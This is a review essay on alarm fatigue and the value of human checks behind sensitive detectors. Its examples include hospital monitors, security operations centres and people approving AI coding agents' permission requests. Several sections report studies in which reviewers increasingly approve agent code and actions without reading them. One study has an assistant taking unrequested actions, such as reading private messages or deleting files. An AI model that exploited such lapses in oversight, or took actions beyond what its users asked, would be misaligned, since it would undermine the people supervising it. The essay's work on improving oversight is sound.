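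Analysts can judge an alert correctly without understanding what caused it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 analysts reviewed six cases from their own security operations centre and said whether each alarm was true or false, and why. They were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Analysts with more expertise or confidence did not give more accurate explanations.

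The 83% is less impressive than it sounds because four of the six cases had harmless causes, such as a scheduled security scan or an unstable wireless connection. An analyst who called every alarm false would probably have been right at least two-thirds of the time. Analysts who have learned that a certain kind of alarm is usually false can judge most of those alarms correctly without finding out what happened, but they would miss the rare attack that looks like a routine scan.

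### Letting AI sort the alerts first

One way to handle the volume of alerts is to have software investigate each one before a person sees it. Wei and colleagues built a system in which one AI agent identifies the type of alert, others look up records about the user and the computer, and another decides whether a person needs to act. Its reported false positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single language model that used the same tools. The system took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single model took 45 seconds. Four of the seven authors work for a security company.

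The results do not include the share of true alerts that the system dismissed, which is the most important figure for safety. They include an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action. This score is an average of the hit rate and the positive predictive value (PPV), and it is low if either one is low. A score of 0.78 is possible with any hit rate from 64% to 100%, so the system could have dismissed anywhere from none to 36% of the alerts that needed action. It was designed to pass on an alert if any part of the investigation raised concern, so the share it dismissed may be towards the lower end of that range.

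If a sorter dismisses a true alert, the analyst never sees it, as happened with the switched-off warning at Guam. Sorting could still make the system safer overall if analysts currently leave most alerts unread, but that depends on how often the sorter and the analyst would each miss an attack. There is little evidence from working centres. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of AI for handling alerts and found that only a small number had tested a system in real operations.

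### 11,429 reviews of code from AI agents

Programmers who work on shared software usually propose each change in a "pull request". Another programmer reviews it and can approve the change, ask for corrections or just leave comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened as people reviewed more pull requests from AI coding agents. The study used public records of 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each completed at least ten.

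The researchers divided the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the earliest group and 42.4% in the latest. The share for which they asked for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments they left on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Even in the latest group, nearly 58% of reviews were not approvals, and most of those only left comments. The change also varied between reviewers. In the second half of their reviews, 52% approved more often than in the first half, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

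Yu and colleagues checked whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. They collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of these requests and 30.7% of the agents' requests. By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below the rate for agents. So approval rose only for code from agents. However, they compared monthly totals and did not follow the same reviewers over time.

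This control cannot show whether the reviewers were wrong to approve more. Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose for the agents' code but not for human code, which would also happen if the agents were getting better. The agents did receive updates during 2025, and the study's main limit is that the researchers had no measure of code quality. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, and half of the reviewers had completed 17 reviews or fewer, so the two are hard to separate.

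The researchers consider the drop in comments a sign of habituation, because they would expect a reviewer who had learned to trust the agents to keep inspecting the code just as thoroughly. But comments often point out faults, so a reviewer who read every line would still leave fewer comments if the code had improved. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might also sensibly inspect its code less.

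The median time from pull request to review also rose, from 3.9 hours in reviewers' early periods to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Yu and colleagues think requests spent longer waiting in a queue, which would suggest overload, but the records don't show when reviewers started reading. To tell habituation from justified trust, researchers would need to know how many faults reviewers let through in each period.

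### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask for permission before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests and suggests that many people are clicking through by reflex. Anthropic was explaining why it decided to replace most of these requests with automatic checks, so it had a reason to present manual approval as ineffective.

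As with doctors' overrides of drug alerts, the approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people decide. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who judged every request perfectly would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

The rule for deciding when to check an alarm also shows when skimming is sensible. Suppose that reading a request properly takes 20 seconds and would always reveal a harmful one. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, catching each one takes about five and a half hours of reading. That is too long to spend preventing the loss of a file that the user can restore in a minute, but well worth it to keep a company's passwords from leaking.

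Programmers seem to follow this logic to some extent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents for software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a closed-off environment where it could do little damage.

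But 34% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One respondent said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. These answers suggest both overload and habituation, though they are only self-reports.

### Careful with the code, less careful with the actions

Reviewing an agent's code does not reveal everything the agent did. An agent may read a file of passwords or send data to an outside service while writing good code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they review agents' code and how they approve agents' actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference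 that could easily be due to chance.

The measure is broad, because it counts anyone who often approves even one of seven types of action without close review. It would include a developer who approves web searches without thinking but reads every deletion command. But approving access to passwords or other sensitive files without close review is harder to defend, and 21% said they often did this.

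Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve some actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many requests they approved. Telling people that agents can be dangerous may therefore do little to change how they approve requests, although a survey at one point in time can't show the effect of a warning.

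Developers might also become worse at judging what agents do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who hand over their work gradually lose the skills and task knowledge they need to supervise it. Rest would not solve this problem. Their evidence comes largely from other forms of automation and AI use, so it is not yet clear how much skill and knowledge people who supervise agents lose, or how quickly.

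### Asking each time or setting rules in advance

If repeated requests wear people down, letting them set rules once might help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

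One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. Members of the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model sorts first | Rules set in advance |
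|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection because people seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Yan did not establish why these people approved more than the others. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected.

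The second group's results are also surprising. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user but only three of the 11 legitimate ones, so 70% of its requests for approval involved unrequested actions, compared with 39% in the first group. In the alarm experiments, people generally responded more as the PPV rose, but this group refused no more of the unrequested actions than people who had to approve everything. Ten requests may have been too few for them to notice the higher PPV.

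Fatigue is unlikely to explain these approvals, since the whole session took about 11 minutes. People may have liked some of the actions. In the first group, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested but harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Because the session was so short, the experiment shows how people respond to requests when they are fresh, but not after months of them. The third group also included people whom Yan recruited later and did not assign at random.

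### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic has also studied how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also stop the agent more often while it is working. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that they do so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

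Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, because someone who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less often. If people approve nearly every request without reading it, they also lose little protection by watching the agent instead.

The increase may be partly a side effect of automatic approval, though. Users who let the agent run have to interrupt it to object, because they no longer get the chance to refuse each action beforehand. People who have used the tool hundreds of times may also do different work from beginners, which gives them more reason to interrupt. The Decoder is more sceptical than Anthropic and describes the rise as small. It is four percentage points, but that nearly doubles the rate of interruptions.

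Developers seem to interrupt agents mainly to keep the work on track. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching the agent is probably the better way to catch a misunderstanding, which becomes clear over several steps and which the user can usually correct afterwards. Watching works poorly for a command that deletes a database in under a second, so the user needs to see a request before it runs, and to have seen few enough other requests that day to read this one.

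## Which remedies restore people's response to alarms?

Removing alarms that need no action is the best-supported remedy. In laboratory studies, people generally respond to a larger share of alarms when more of them are true. Hospital studies have shown that staff can greatly reduce the number of alarms, but few have tested whether staff then respond better or fewer patients are harmed.

Many remedies also lose some true alarms. An emergency gets a response only if the detector catches it and somebody answers, so a remedy has to raise the response rate enough to offset the drop in detection. In the first worked example, a higher threshold raised the positive predictive value (PPV) from 9% to nearly half but lowered the hit rate from 99% to 94%. If staff had answered 70% of true alarms before, they would need to answer about 74% afterwards to respond to as many emergencies. Staff who already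 answered more than 95% could not make up the loss even by answering every alarm.

### Wider limits and short delays

Hospitals can widen a monitor's alarm limits or add a delay so that it stays silent if the reading recovers within seconds. Small changes can have large effects because many readings hover near a limit. *An Evidence Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance* reports that Johns Hopkins Hospital lowered the limit for blood oxygen from 90% to 88% in one unit and had 63% fewer oxygen alarms. Among patients recovering from anaesthesia, a 15-second delay reduced low-oxygen alarms by 60%.

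Both changes also postpone true alarms. A 15-second delay may not matter when a patient's oxygen level is falling slowly, but a patient whose heart has stopped needs help at once. A hospital therefore can't use the same delay for every alarm.

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of intensive care studies, describes a study in which staff adjusted the alarm limits for heart and breathing rate by 15%. Alarms that required no action fell by 43%, reportedly without compromising safety. But serious harm is rare, so a small study can easily miss it. Even if none of 300 patients comes to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1%.

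Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire began monitoring patients continuously after surgery and paging a nurse when a reading crossed a limit. Dartmouth Medical School (2010) announced that emergency rescue calls had then fallen from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient days. The limits were very wide, with an alarm only if blood oxygen fell below 80% or the heart rate went below 50 or above 140, according to APSF (2012), a publication on safety in anaesthesia.

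The study behind the announcement, *Impact of pulse oximetry surveillance on rescue events* (2010), compared the 11 months before Dartmouth added monitoring with the 10 months after, so it can't show what happens when a hospital widens the limits on monitors it already has. But it suggests that a system with very wide limits can still alert staff in time to help many patients. When Dartmouth extended the system, outcomes improved on all surgical units but not on medical ones.

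### Controlled studies of fewer alarms

In a children's intensive care unit, staff used a daily safety meeting to discuss alarm data for stable patients who had many alarms. Clinicians then adjusted the settings for 42% of these patients, compared with 24% of a control group, and the patients had about 116 fewer high-priority alarms a day than the controls. The researchers saw no unexpected emergencies. Concentrating on the worst sources is efficient because a few sources can produce most of the alarms, as in the Washington Metro, where repairing 100 track circuits would have removed most of them. But the study's main result was again the number of alarms, rather than how staff responded to them.

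*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* comes closer to measuring how people respond to alarms. Nurses who used a reminder tool adjusted limits and cancelled unnecessary alarms more often than a control group. Their response times also improved, but this was relative to their own earlier times, so practice or knowing they were being timed could explain it.

In a simulator experiment, Shanmugham and colleagues randomly assigned 30 nurses and nursing assistants to two groups, which looked after three mannequins. The monitor gave one group 18 alarms on its default settings and the other 11 on settings fitted to the patient. Staff addressed 68.9% of alarms on the default settings and 86.7% on the fitted ones. Of the alarms they addressed, they handled 9.5% wrongly on the default settings and 2.6% on the fitted ones.

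The response rate may have risen because staff had fewer nonactionable alarms to ignore, not because they answered more of the alarms that mattered. Both groups received the same eight actionable alarms, but the fitted settings removed seven of the ten nonactionable ones. If staff in both groups answered all eight actionable alarms and 44% of the others, the response rate would be 69% on the default settings and 85% on the fitted ones, almost exactly what the researchers found. The lower error rate is better evidence that fewer alarms helped.

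One large randomised trial did measure harm. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) studied alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling leaves a bed or chair. In earlier research they cite, 52% of these alarms were false, and nurses outside the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive, by which time a patient may already have fallen. Eighteen wards in Melbourne started with their usual alarms, then switched in random order to using few or none.

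Representatives of the hospitals in the trial had voted that fall alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 patient days. Wards that reduced alarm use had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 patient days, with an upper confidence limit of 2.00, just inside that margin. Wards told to eliminate the alarms had an estimated 0.90 more falls, with an upper limit of 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase. Patients on those wards reported that their sleep was less disturbed.

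Wards often didn't follow their assignment, which makes any difference harder to detect. Those assigned to use no alarms did so in only 29 of 45 monthly counts. The trial tested whether these alarms were worth having and did not list response to the remaining alarms as an outcome, so it can't show whether nurses began answering them faster.

New settings can also fail to change how staff feel about alarms. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default settings of heart monitors in an intensive care unit and trained the nurses, but concluded in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* that this was not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Ten years later, the review *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* found only limited direct evidence that alarm management improves surveillance or patient safety.

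### Letting software suppress false alarms

Widening an alarm's limits silences true alarms as well as false ones if both fall in the same range. Machine learning can tell them apart better by using more information. For example, if the heart's electrical signal looks chaotic but the pulse in the finger is steady, the alarm is probably false.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, tested such a program on a public collection of 5,037 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly heart rhythm. Experts had judged 71% of the alarms false. The program keeps each alarm, suppresses it or refers it for review, and the user sets the maximum share of suppressed alarms that may be true. The table applies the published percentages to the 482 alarms in the final test and counts referred alarms as remaining.

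| | No suppression | Maximum of 5% | Maximum of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms remaining | 345 | 87 | 43 |
| True alarms remaining | 137 | 135 | 125 |
| Share of remaining alarms that are true | 28% | 61% | 74% |
| Share of remaining true alarms that staff must answer to break even, if they answered 90% before | 90% | 91% | 99% |

The stricter setting suppressed about 75% of false alarms and lost 1.5% of true ones, so even a small improvement in response would make up for the loss. The looser setting suppressed 87% of false alarms but lost about 9% of true ones. Staff who already answered 90% of alarms would then have to answer almost all the remaining true ones to catch as many as before.

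When most alarms are false, a system can stay within the maximum and still suppress a large share of the true alarms. In a larger set of test runs with the 10% setting, 690 of the 10,138 suppressed alarms were true. That is about 7% of the suppressed alarms, well within the maximum, but 16% of all the true alarms.

The 1.5% is also uncertain because it represents about two alarms out of 137. The true figure could easily be 5%. Syed and Yasaei used stored recordings, so no nurse responded to the shorter list of alarms. Their statistical guarantee assumes that alarms are independent, but many came from the same recording.

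Other recent results show less clearly how many true alarms are lost. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) reports a score of 85 on the same collection, compared with 83 for Syed and Yasaei's program. The score penalises a lost true alarm more heavily than a remaining false one, but it combines the two, so a hospital can't tell from the score alone how many true alarms a program loses. On the 482 test alarms, a program could score 85 by losing no true alarms and leaving 72 false ones, or by losing ten true alarms and leaving 28 false ones.

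*Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) tested a program that filters alarms for patients whom hospitals monitor at home. The program suppressed 82 of 98 simulated false alarms. The test included no true alarms, so a program that suppressed every alarm would have scored 100%.

*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cut the alerts from four large cloud services by about 95%. Its filter looks for alerts that are present nearly all the time, on the assumption that these are noise. They often are, but a real, unrepaired fault can also set off an alert all day. Most of the company's systems gave at least 200 alerts a minute, so a 95% cut would still leave at least ten a minute, which is far too many for one operator by the industrial benchmarks.

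Yu and colleagues also used AI to propose better rules for generating alerts. Engineers accepted 375 of its 1,174 proposals. Reviewing proposals takes more human effort than filtering, but it lets someone who knows the system object before an alert disappears.

### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how likely the danger is to be real. For example, an amber light might mean "possibly" and a red one "probably". The detector can still report every doubtful case, while people save their quickest response for the red light.

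Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in the checking experiment described earlier, where the ordinary alarm had a PPV of 43%. For half of the 60 students, the same 68 alerts appeared as 16 red alarms, of which 88% were true, and 52 amber warnings, of which 29% were true. Among students who couldn't check, those with the ordinary alarm answered about 70% of all alerts. Those with the graded alarm answered 99% of the red ones and 31% of the amber ones, made fewer wrong decisions, and completed more of their other work.

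However, grading did not clearly reduce missed emergencies. Students who couldn't check had no way to tell true ambers from false ones, so they presumably answered both at the same rate. On that assumption, they answered about 14 true reds and five true ambers, or 19 of 29 true alerts. Students with the ordinary alarm would have answered about 20. Most of the improvement was a drop in needless responses, from about 27 to 14. The cry-wolf effect now applied to the amber warnings, which included half of the true alerts.

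Graded alarms seem more useful when people can check whether an alarm is true. Students who could check graded alarms acted on 63% of the red ones without checking and checked 92% of the amber ones. They made no fewer wrong decisions than students who could check an ordinary alarm, but they had more time for other work.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found that adding a middle alert level for close calls did not generally make pilots faster or more accurate. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. They did this with both an ordinary alert and one with the extra level. In the first experiment, they steered slightly worse with the extra level. In the second, they detected these aircraft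 less accurately with it when steering was difficult.

The PPVs at each level may explain much of the disagreement:

| Experiment | Ordinary alert | Graded alert, top level | Graded alert, middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and Colcombe, experiment 1 | 78% | 81% | 48% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, experiment 2 | 72% | 71% | 50% |
| Wiczorek and Manzey | 43% | 88% | 29% |

The pilots' top-level alert was hardly more reliable than the ordinary one, so they had little reason to treat it differently. In the chemical plant, by contrast, the red alarm was twice as likely to be true as an ordinary one. Wiczorek and Manzey also doubt that the pilots' alert was a real likelihood alarm, because its levels reflected how close the other aircraft would come.

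The Berlin researchers later compared two-, three- and four-level alarms with an ordinary alarm that had a higher threshold. Students couldn't check any of the alarms. The four-level alarm helped students tell faulty containers from good ones better than an ordinary alarm with a low threshold did, but the three-level alarm had no statistically significant advantage. Students seem to have simplified the four levels, since ten of 14 ignored most of the lowest warnings and half answered nearly all of the next level up.

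Students missed the fewest faulty containers with the higher-threshold alarm, although that alarm detected fewer of them. The published settings imply that it detected about 22 of 30, compared with 29 for the low-threshold alarm. But 69% of its alarms were true, and students answered essentially all of them. The low-threshold alarm would have led to fewer misses only if students had answered more than about three-quarters of its true alarms, but they did not answer that many.

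This is the clearest experimental case of a less sensitive detector making the whole system more sensitive. The result depended on a high base rate of faulty containers (30%). Manufacturers may also be reluctant to sell a detector that misses a quarter of emergencies, because people will blame the detector for those misses but may blame the operator for an unanswered alarm.

### Telling people that alarms are more reliable

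Under expectation matching, people respond according to how many alarms they believe are true, so changing the belief should change the response. In *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect*, Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) told 20 people that false alarms were rarer than they really were, and these people responded to more alarms.

The gain may not last, because people also learn from experience. Suppose a manager says that 75% of alarms are true when the real figure is 25%. After 20 alarms, an operator who learns the cause of each will typically have seen five true ones. If the manager were right, the chance of seeing five or fewer would be about four in a million. The operator would then have reason to distrust both the alarm and the manager, even when a better detector arrives and the manager truthfully says so.

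A false belief about an alarm's reliability can last longer if people seldom learn whether each alarm was true, but then they also can't correct the belief when it leads them to waste effort, so honest information is safer. Operators who have stopped responding to a detector may not notice that engineers have repaired it. Telling them its new positive predictive value (the share of its alarms that are true) could restore their response faster than experience alone would.

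Making alarms sound more urgent had only a modest effect in Bliss's earlier experiment. Urgent sounds can still help people pick out the most serious alarms, but none will stand out if a manufacturer makes every alarm sound urgent.

### Planting test cases

When real dangers are very rare, people can become worse at spotting them even if they keep looking. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for targets in cluttered pictures. They missed about 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find a target need more evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner.

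Airport security uses a remedy called threat image projection. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. As a result, screeners find weapon images far more often than passengers carry weapons.

Wolfe and colleagues tested a related remedy in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped them keep detecting targets when they became rare again. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe and colleagues found the same pattern among 125 new American screeners. The screeners detected more threats in a block where half of the simulated bags contained one, and they did better in the low-prevalence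 block that followed than in the earlier low-prevalence blocks. But that test came straight after the high-prevalence block, so it doesn't show how often working screeners would need another.

Researchers disagree about how often people miss rare targets because they fail to see them. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people could correct their previous answer, and they caught many of their own misses. They had noticed the target but pressed the "nothing there" button too quickly out of habit. If that is the main cause, an "undo" button would be a simpler remedy than planted targets. Wolfe's group later found that people searching more complex images still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

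These experiments are about search, in which people at least look at every picture, whereas an operator who ignores alarms would never see the planted case. Planting could still work by making alarms more worth checking. If one in 1,000 alarms is true and a manager adds 50 test alarms, 51 of the 1,050 will need a response, and the PPV the operator experiences rises from 0.1% to nearly 5%. The tests also measure performance. If the operator catches 45 of the 50, the manager knows that the operator would catch about 90% of similar dangers. Learning this from real dangers could take decades.

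A planted test has to resemble a real danger, because people who learn to recognise the tests may answer only those. Answering it also has to cause little disruption. A screener loses a few seconds on a planted weapon, but a nurse who hurries to a planted alarm leaves another patient and experiences one more false alarm. Planted cases therefore suit work on a screen better than work at a bedside.

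### Requiring a response to every alarm

An organisation can also require people to respond to every alarm, as aviation does with collision avoidance commands. This prevents both probability matching and ignoring alarms. The rule makes sense if a needless response does little harm compared with a miss, and if the person seldom has better information than the detector. An air traffic controller who has already told a pilot to turn has better information, so requiring controllers to act on every conflict alert would mostly waste time.

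People also need time to respond. If alarms arrive at random six times an hour and each takes five minutes, the responder is busy half the time, so about half of the alarms will arrive while they are still dealing with an earlier one. Even though the average workload looks manageable, the response rule has to cover which alarm comes first or who else will answer. People cannot follow any such rule during an alarm flood.

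The required response should be specific enough that somebody can tell whether it happened, such as "climb" rather than "be aware." If the rule requires only acknowledging the alarm, a busy person can comply by pressing a button without looking. The bedside rule in the Swedish emergency departments reduced this risk, and it was probably easier to follow because it covered only the most severe alarms.

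A rule that staff must answer every alarm can also hide a bad detector, because the organisation can no longer tell from their response rate that most alarms are useless. It needs another way to find out, such as having staff record what they found each time, and somebody with the authority to repair or remove the alarms that are nearly always false. Otherwise the rule only moves the burden onto the staff, as it did with the controller who had to keep passing on altitude warnings he knew were wrong.

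## When does a human check behind a sensitive automated flag add safety?

A human check adds safety if the system would otherwise let flagged cases through, and if people examine most of the flags and recognise the dangerous cases among them. A very sensitive detector makes this difficult because it can produce far more flags than people will examine. Lowering a detector's threshold can therefore let more dangerous cases through, even though the detector flags more of them.

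### The share of dangerous cases stopped

Suppose that software flags suspicious payments, a bank employee examines the flags, and every payment goes ahead unless the employee stops it. Then

share of dangerous cases stopped = s × r × h

Here s is the detector's hit rate, the share of dangerous cases it flags. Of those flagged cases, r is the share that somebody actually examines, and h is the share of examined cases that the examiner recognises as dangerous. If a bank's detector flags 95% of dangerous payments, and staff examine half of those and recognise 90% of the ones they examine, the bank stops 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 43%, of dangerous payments. The result can never exceed the smallest of the three shares, so a bank that examines half of its true flags stops at most half of the dangerous payments, however good its software and staff are.

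"Really examines" excludes opening a case and approving it unread. A log of completed reviews can therefore overstate r.

A check on flagged cases alone, whether by a person or a machine, can remove false alarms but can't find what the detector missed. In Cazares's example, the imaginary cargo scanner described earlier flags 590 items, of which 90 contain explosives, and misses ten other items with explosives. A second scanner then examines only the flagged items and gives an alarm for 113 of them, including 88 with explosives. The positive predictive value (PPV) rises from 15% to 78%, but the hit rate falls from 90% to 88% because the second scanner misses two more items with explosives and never examines the ten that the first one missed.

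Cazares says the second scanner's higher PPV could come from better technology or from the larger share of explosives among the items it examines. In this example, the larger share of explosives explains nearly all of the difference. Both scanners wrongly flag 5% of the harmless items they examine, and the second catches 98% of the explosives it examines. If the second scanner examined all 10,100 items at those rates, its PPV would be only about 16%.

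### Release, hold or block

The formula applies to systems that release a flagged case if nobody examines it. Other systems hold the case until somebody decides, or block it unless somebody overrules the software.

| Default | A flagged case that nobody examines | What an accurate examination achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Release | goes ahead | stops dangerous cases |
| Hold | waits | ends the wait for harmless cases |
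| Block | does not go ahead | frees harmless cases |

If the system blocks flagged cases, it stops every dangerous case that the detector flags, except those that an examiner wrongly frees:

share stopped = s × (1 − r × (1 − h))

Without an examiner, the share of harmful cases stopped equals the detector's sensitivity, s. A human check can only lower that share, so in this narrow sense it makes the system less safe. But without the check, every harmless case that is flagged gets refused, and the organisation will probably come under pressure to raise the threshold or switch the detector off. The check can therefore add safety indirectly, by making a sensitive detector tolerable.

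Holding a flagged case until someone checks it works only where waiting does little harm. A bank can delay a payment for an hour, but a hospital can't pause a patient's heart failure until a nurse arrives, so bedside alarms always work by release, whatever the hospital's policy. Holding also creates a queue, and if staff clear it by approving cases unread, the system in practice releases them.

### A worked example

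Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are dangerous. Detector A catches 80% of the dangerous cases and falsely flags 0.5% of the safe ones. Detector B catches 95% of the dangerous cases and falsely flags 5% of the safe ones. A third option adds an automatic filter behind detector B. The filter passes on 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, and its errors are independent of B's.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector B and filter |
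|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases flagged | 80 | 95 | about 85 |
| All flags | about 580 | 5,090 | 585 |
| Share of flags that are true | 14% | 1.9% | 15% |
| Dangerous cases stopped if people match | about 11 | about 2 | about 12 |
| Dangerous cases stopped if staff can examine 600 flags perfectly | 80 | about 11 | about 85 |

These numbers are illustrative. Both rows of outcomes assume that the system releases unexamined flags, and each makes further assumptions about people.

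The row for probability matching assumes that people can't tell true flags from false ones and that answering a flag stops the case. Under these assumptions, detector B does worse than detector A because people would answer only 1.9% of its flags. That response rate is an extrapolation, since the lowest PPV in the matching experiments described earlier was 10%.

As in the earlier experiments, individual people may differ widely from the average. If some operators behind detector A answered every flag and the rest answered none, an average of 11 dangerous cases a day could mean 80 on one day in seven and none on the other days.

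The bottom row depends mostly on the limit of 600 flags. Staff with detector A can examine every flag, while staff with detector B can examine only 12% of them and so find about 12% of the 95 dangerous cases. If staff had time for all 5,090 flags, detector B would be the better choice, because they would stop 95 dangerous cases, compared with 80 using detector A.

Staff might also examine more flags by spending less time on each. If 600 examinations take 40 hours, or four minutes each, doing 5,090 in the same time leaves 28 seconds for each. The hurried examiners would still stop more dangerous cases as long as they recognised more than 12% of them. But they may also stop many harmless cases, and even without time pressure, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

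The filter's benefit depends on how independent its errors are from the detector's. Two programs that use the same data are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the filter passed on half of B's false flags instead of a tenth, about 2,580 flags would remain, and staff who could examine 600 would stop about 20 dangerous cases instead of 85. A buyer therefore needs to test the filter on cases the detector has flagged, because its error rates on ordinary cases may be much lower.

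The comparison changes if the system blocks every flagged case by default until someone clears it. Detector B then stops 95 dangerous cases and detector A stops 80. With 600 perfect examinations, A leaves no harmless cases blocked, but B leaves about 4,400, or nearly 300 needless refusals for each extra dangerous case it stops. That may be acceptable when screening air cargo for explosives but far too many for card payments. If the system instead holds flagged cases until someone examines them, and the 100,000 cases arrive every day, B's queue grows by about 4,500 a day.

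Staff could also check unflagged cases for dangerous ones the detector missed. Detector A leaves 20 dangerous cases among the roughly 99,400 it doesn't flag, or about one in 5,000. A person who examined 600 unflagged cases at random would have roughly a one in nine chance of finding any of them. This kind of review is useful for discovering that a detector is much worse than its makers believed, but it's a very slow way to make up for an ordinary miss rate.

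### Choosing the threshold for the people who respond

Detectors A and B are almost equally good at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. If their readings follow the bell curves of textbook signal detection theory, d′, which measures this ability, is 3.4 for A and 3.3 for B. They differ mainly in where the designer set the threshold. The next table shows the effect of raising B's threshold, again for 100,000 cases of which 100 are dangerous.

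| False alarm rate | Flags | True flags | Stopped if staff examine every flag | Stopped if staff examine at most 600 | Stopped if people match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,090 | 95 | 95 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 576 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 10 |
| 0.02% | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 27 |

The best of these three thresholds depends on how staff handle the flags as well as on the detector. The lowest is best if staff examine every flag, the middle one if they can examine 600, and the highest if they match.

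Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, mathematically modeled the automatic monitor and the human operator as two parts of a single detection system. Both observe the same process through noisy channels whose errors partly overlap, and the operator can examine the data after an alert. Sorkin and Woods found that the system's performance depends heavily on how the machine's threshold interacts with the operator's monitoring strategy.

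Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the automatic monitor the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this choice does not give the best performance for the combined system of person and machine. They also found that the combined system may reach only a narrow range of hit and error rates, so a designer can't assume that a good operator will make up for a badly set monitor. They concluded that designers could greatly improve performance by setting the monitor with the operator's workload in mind.

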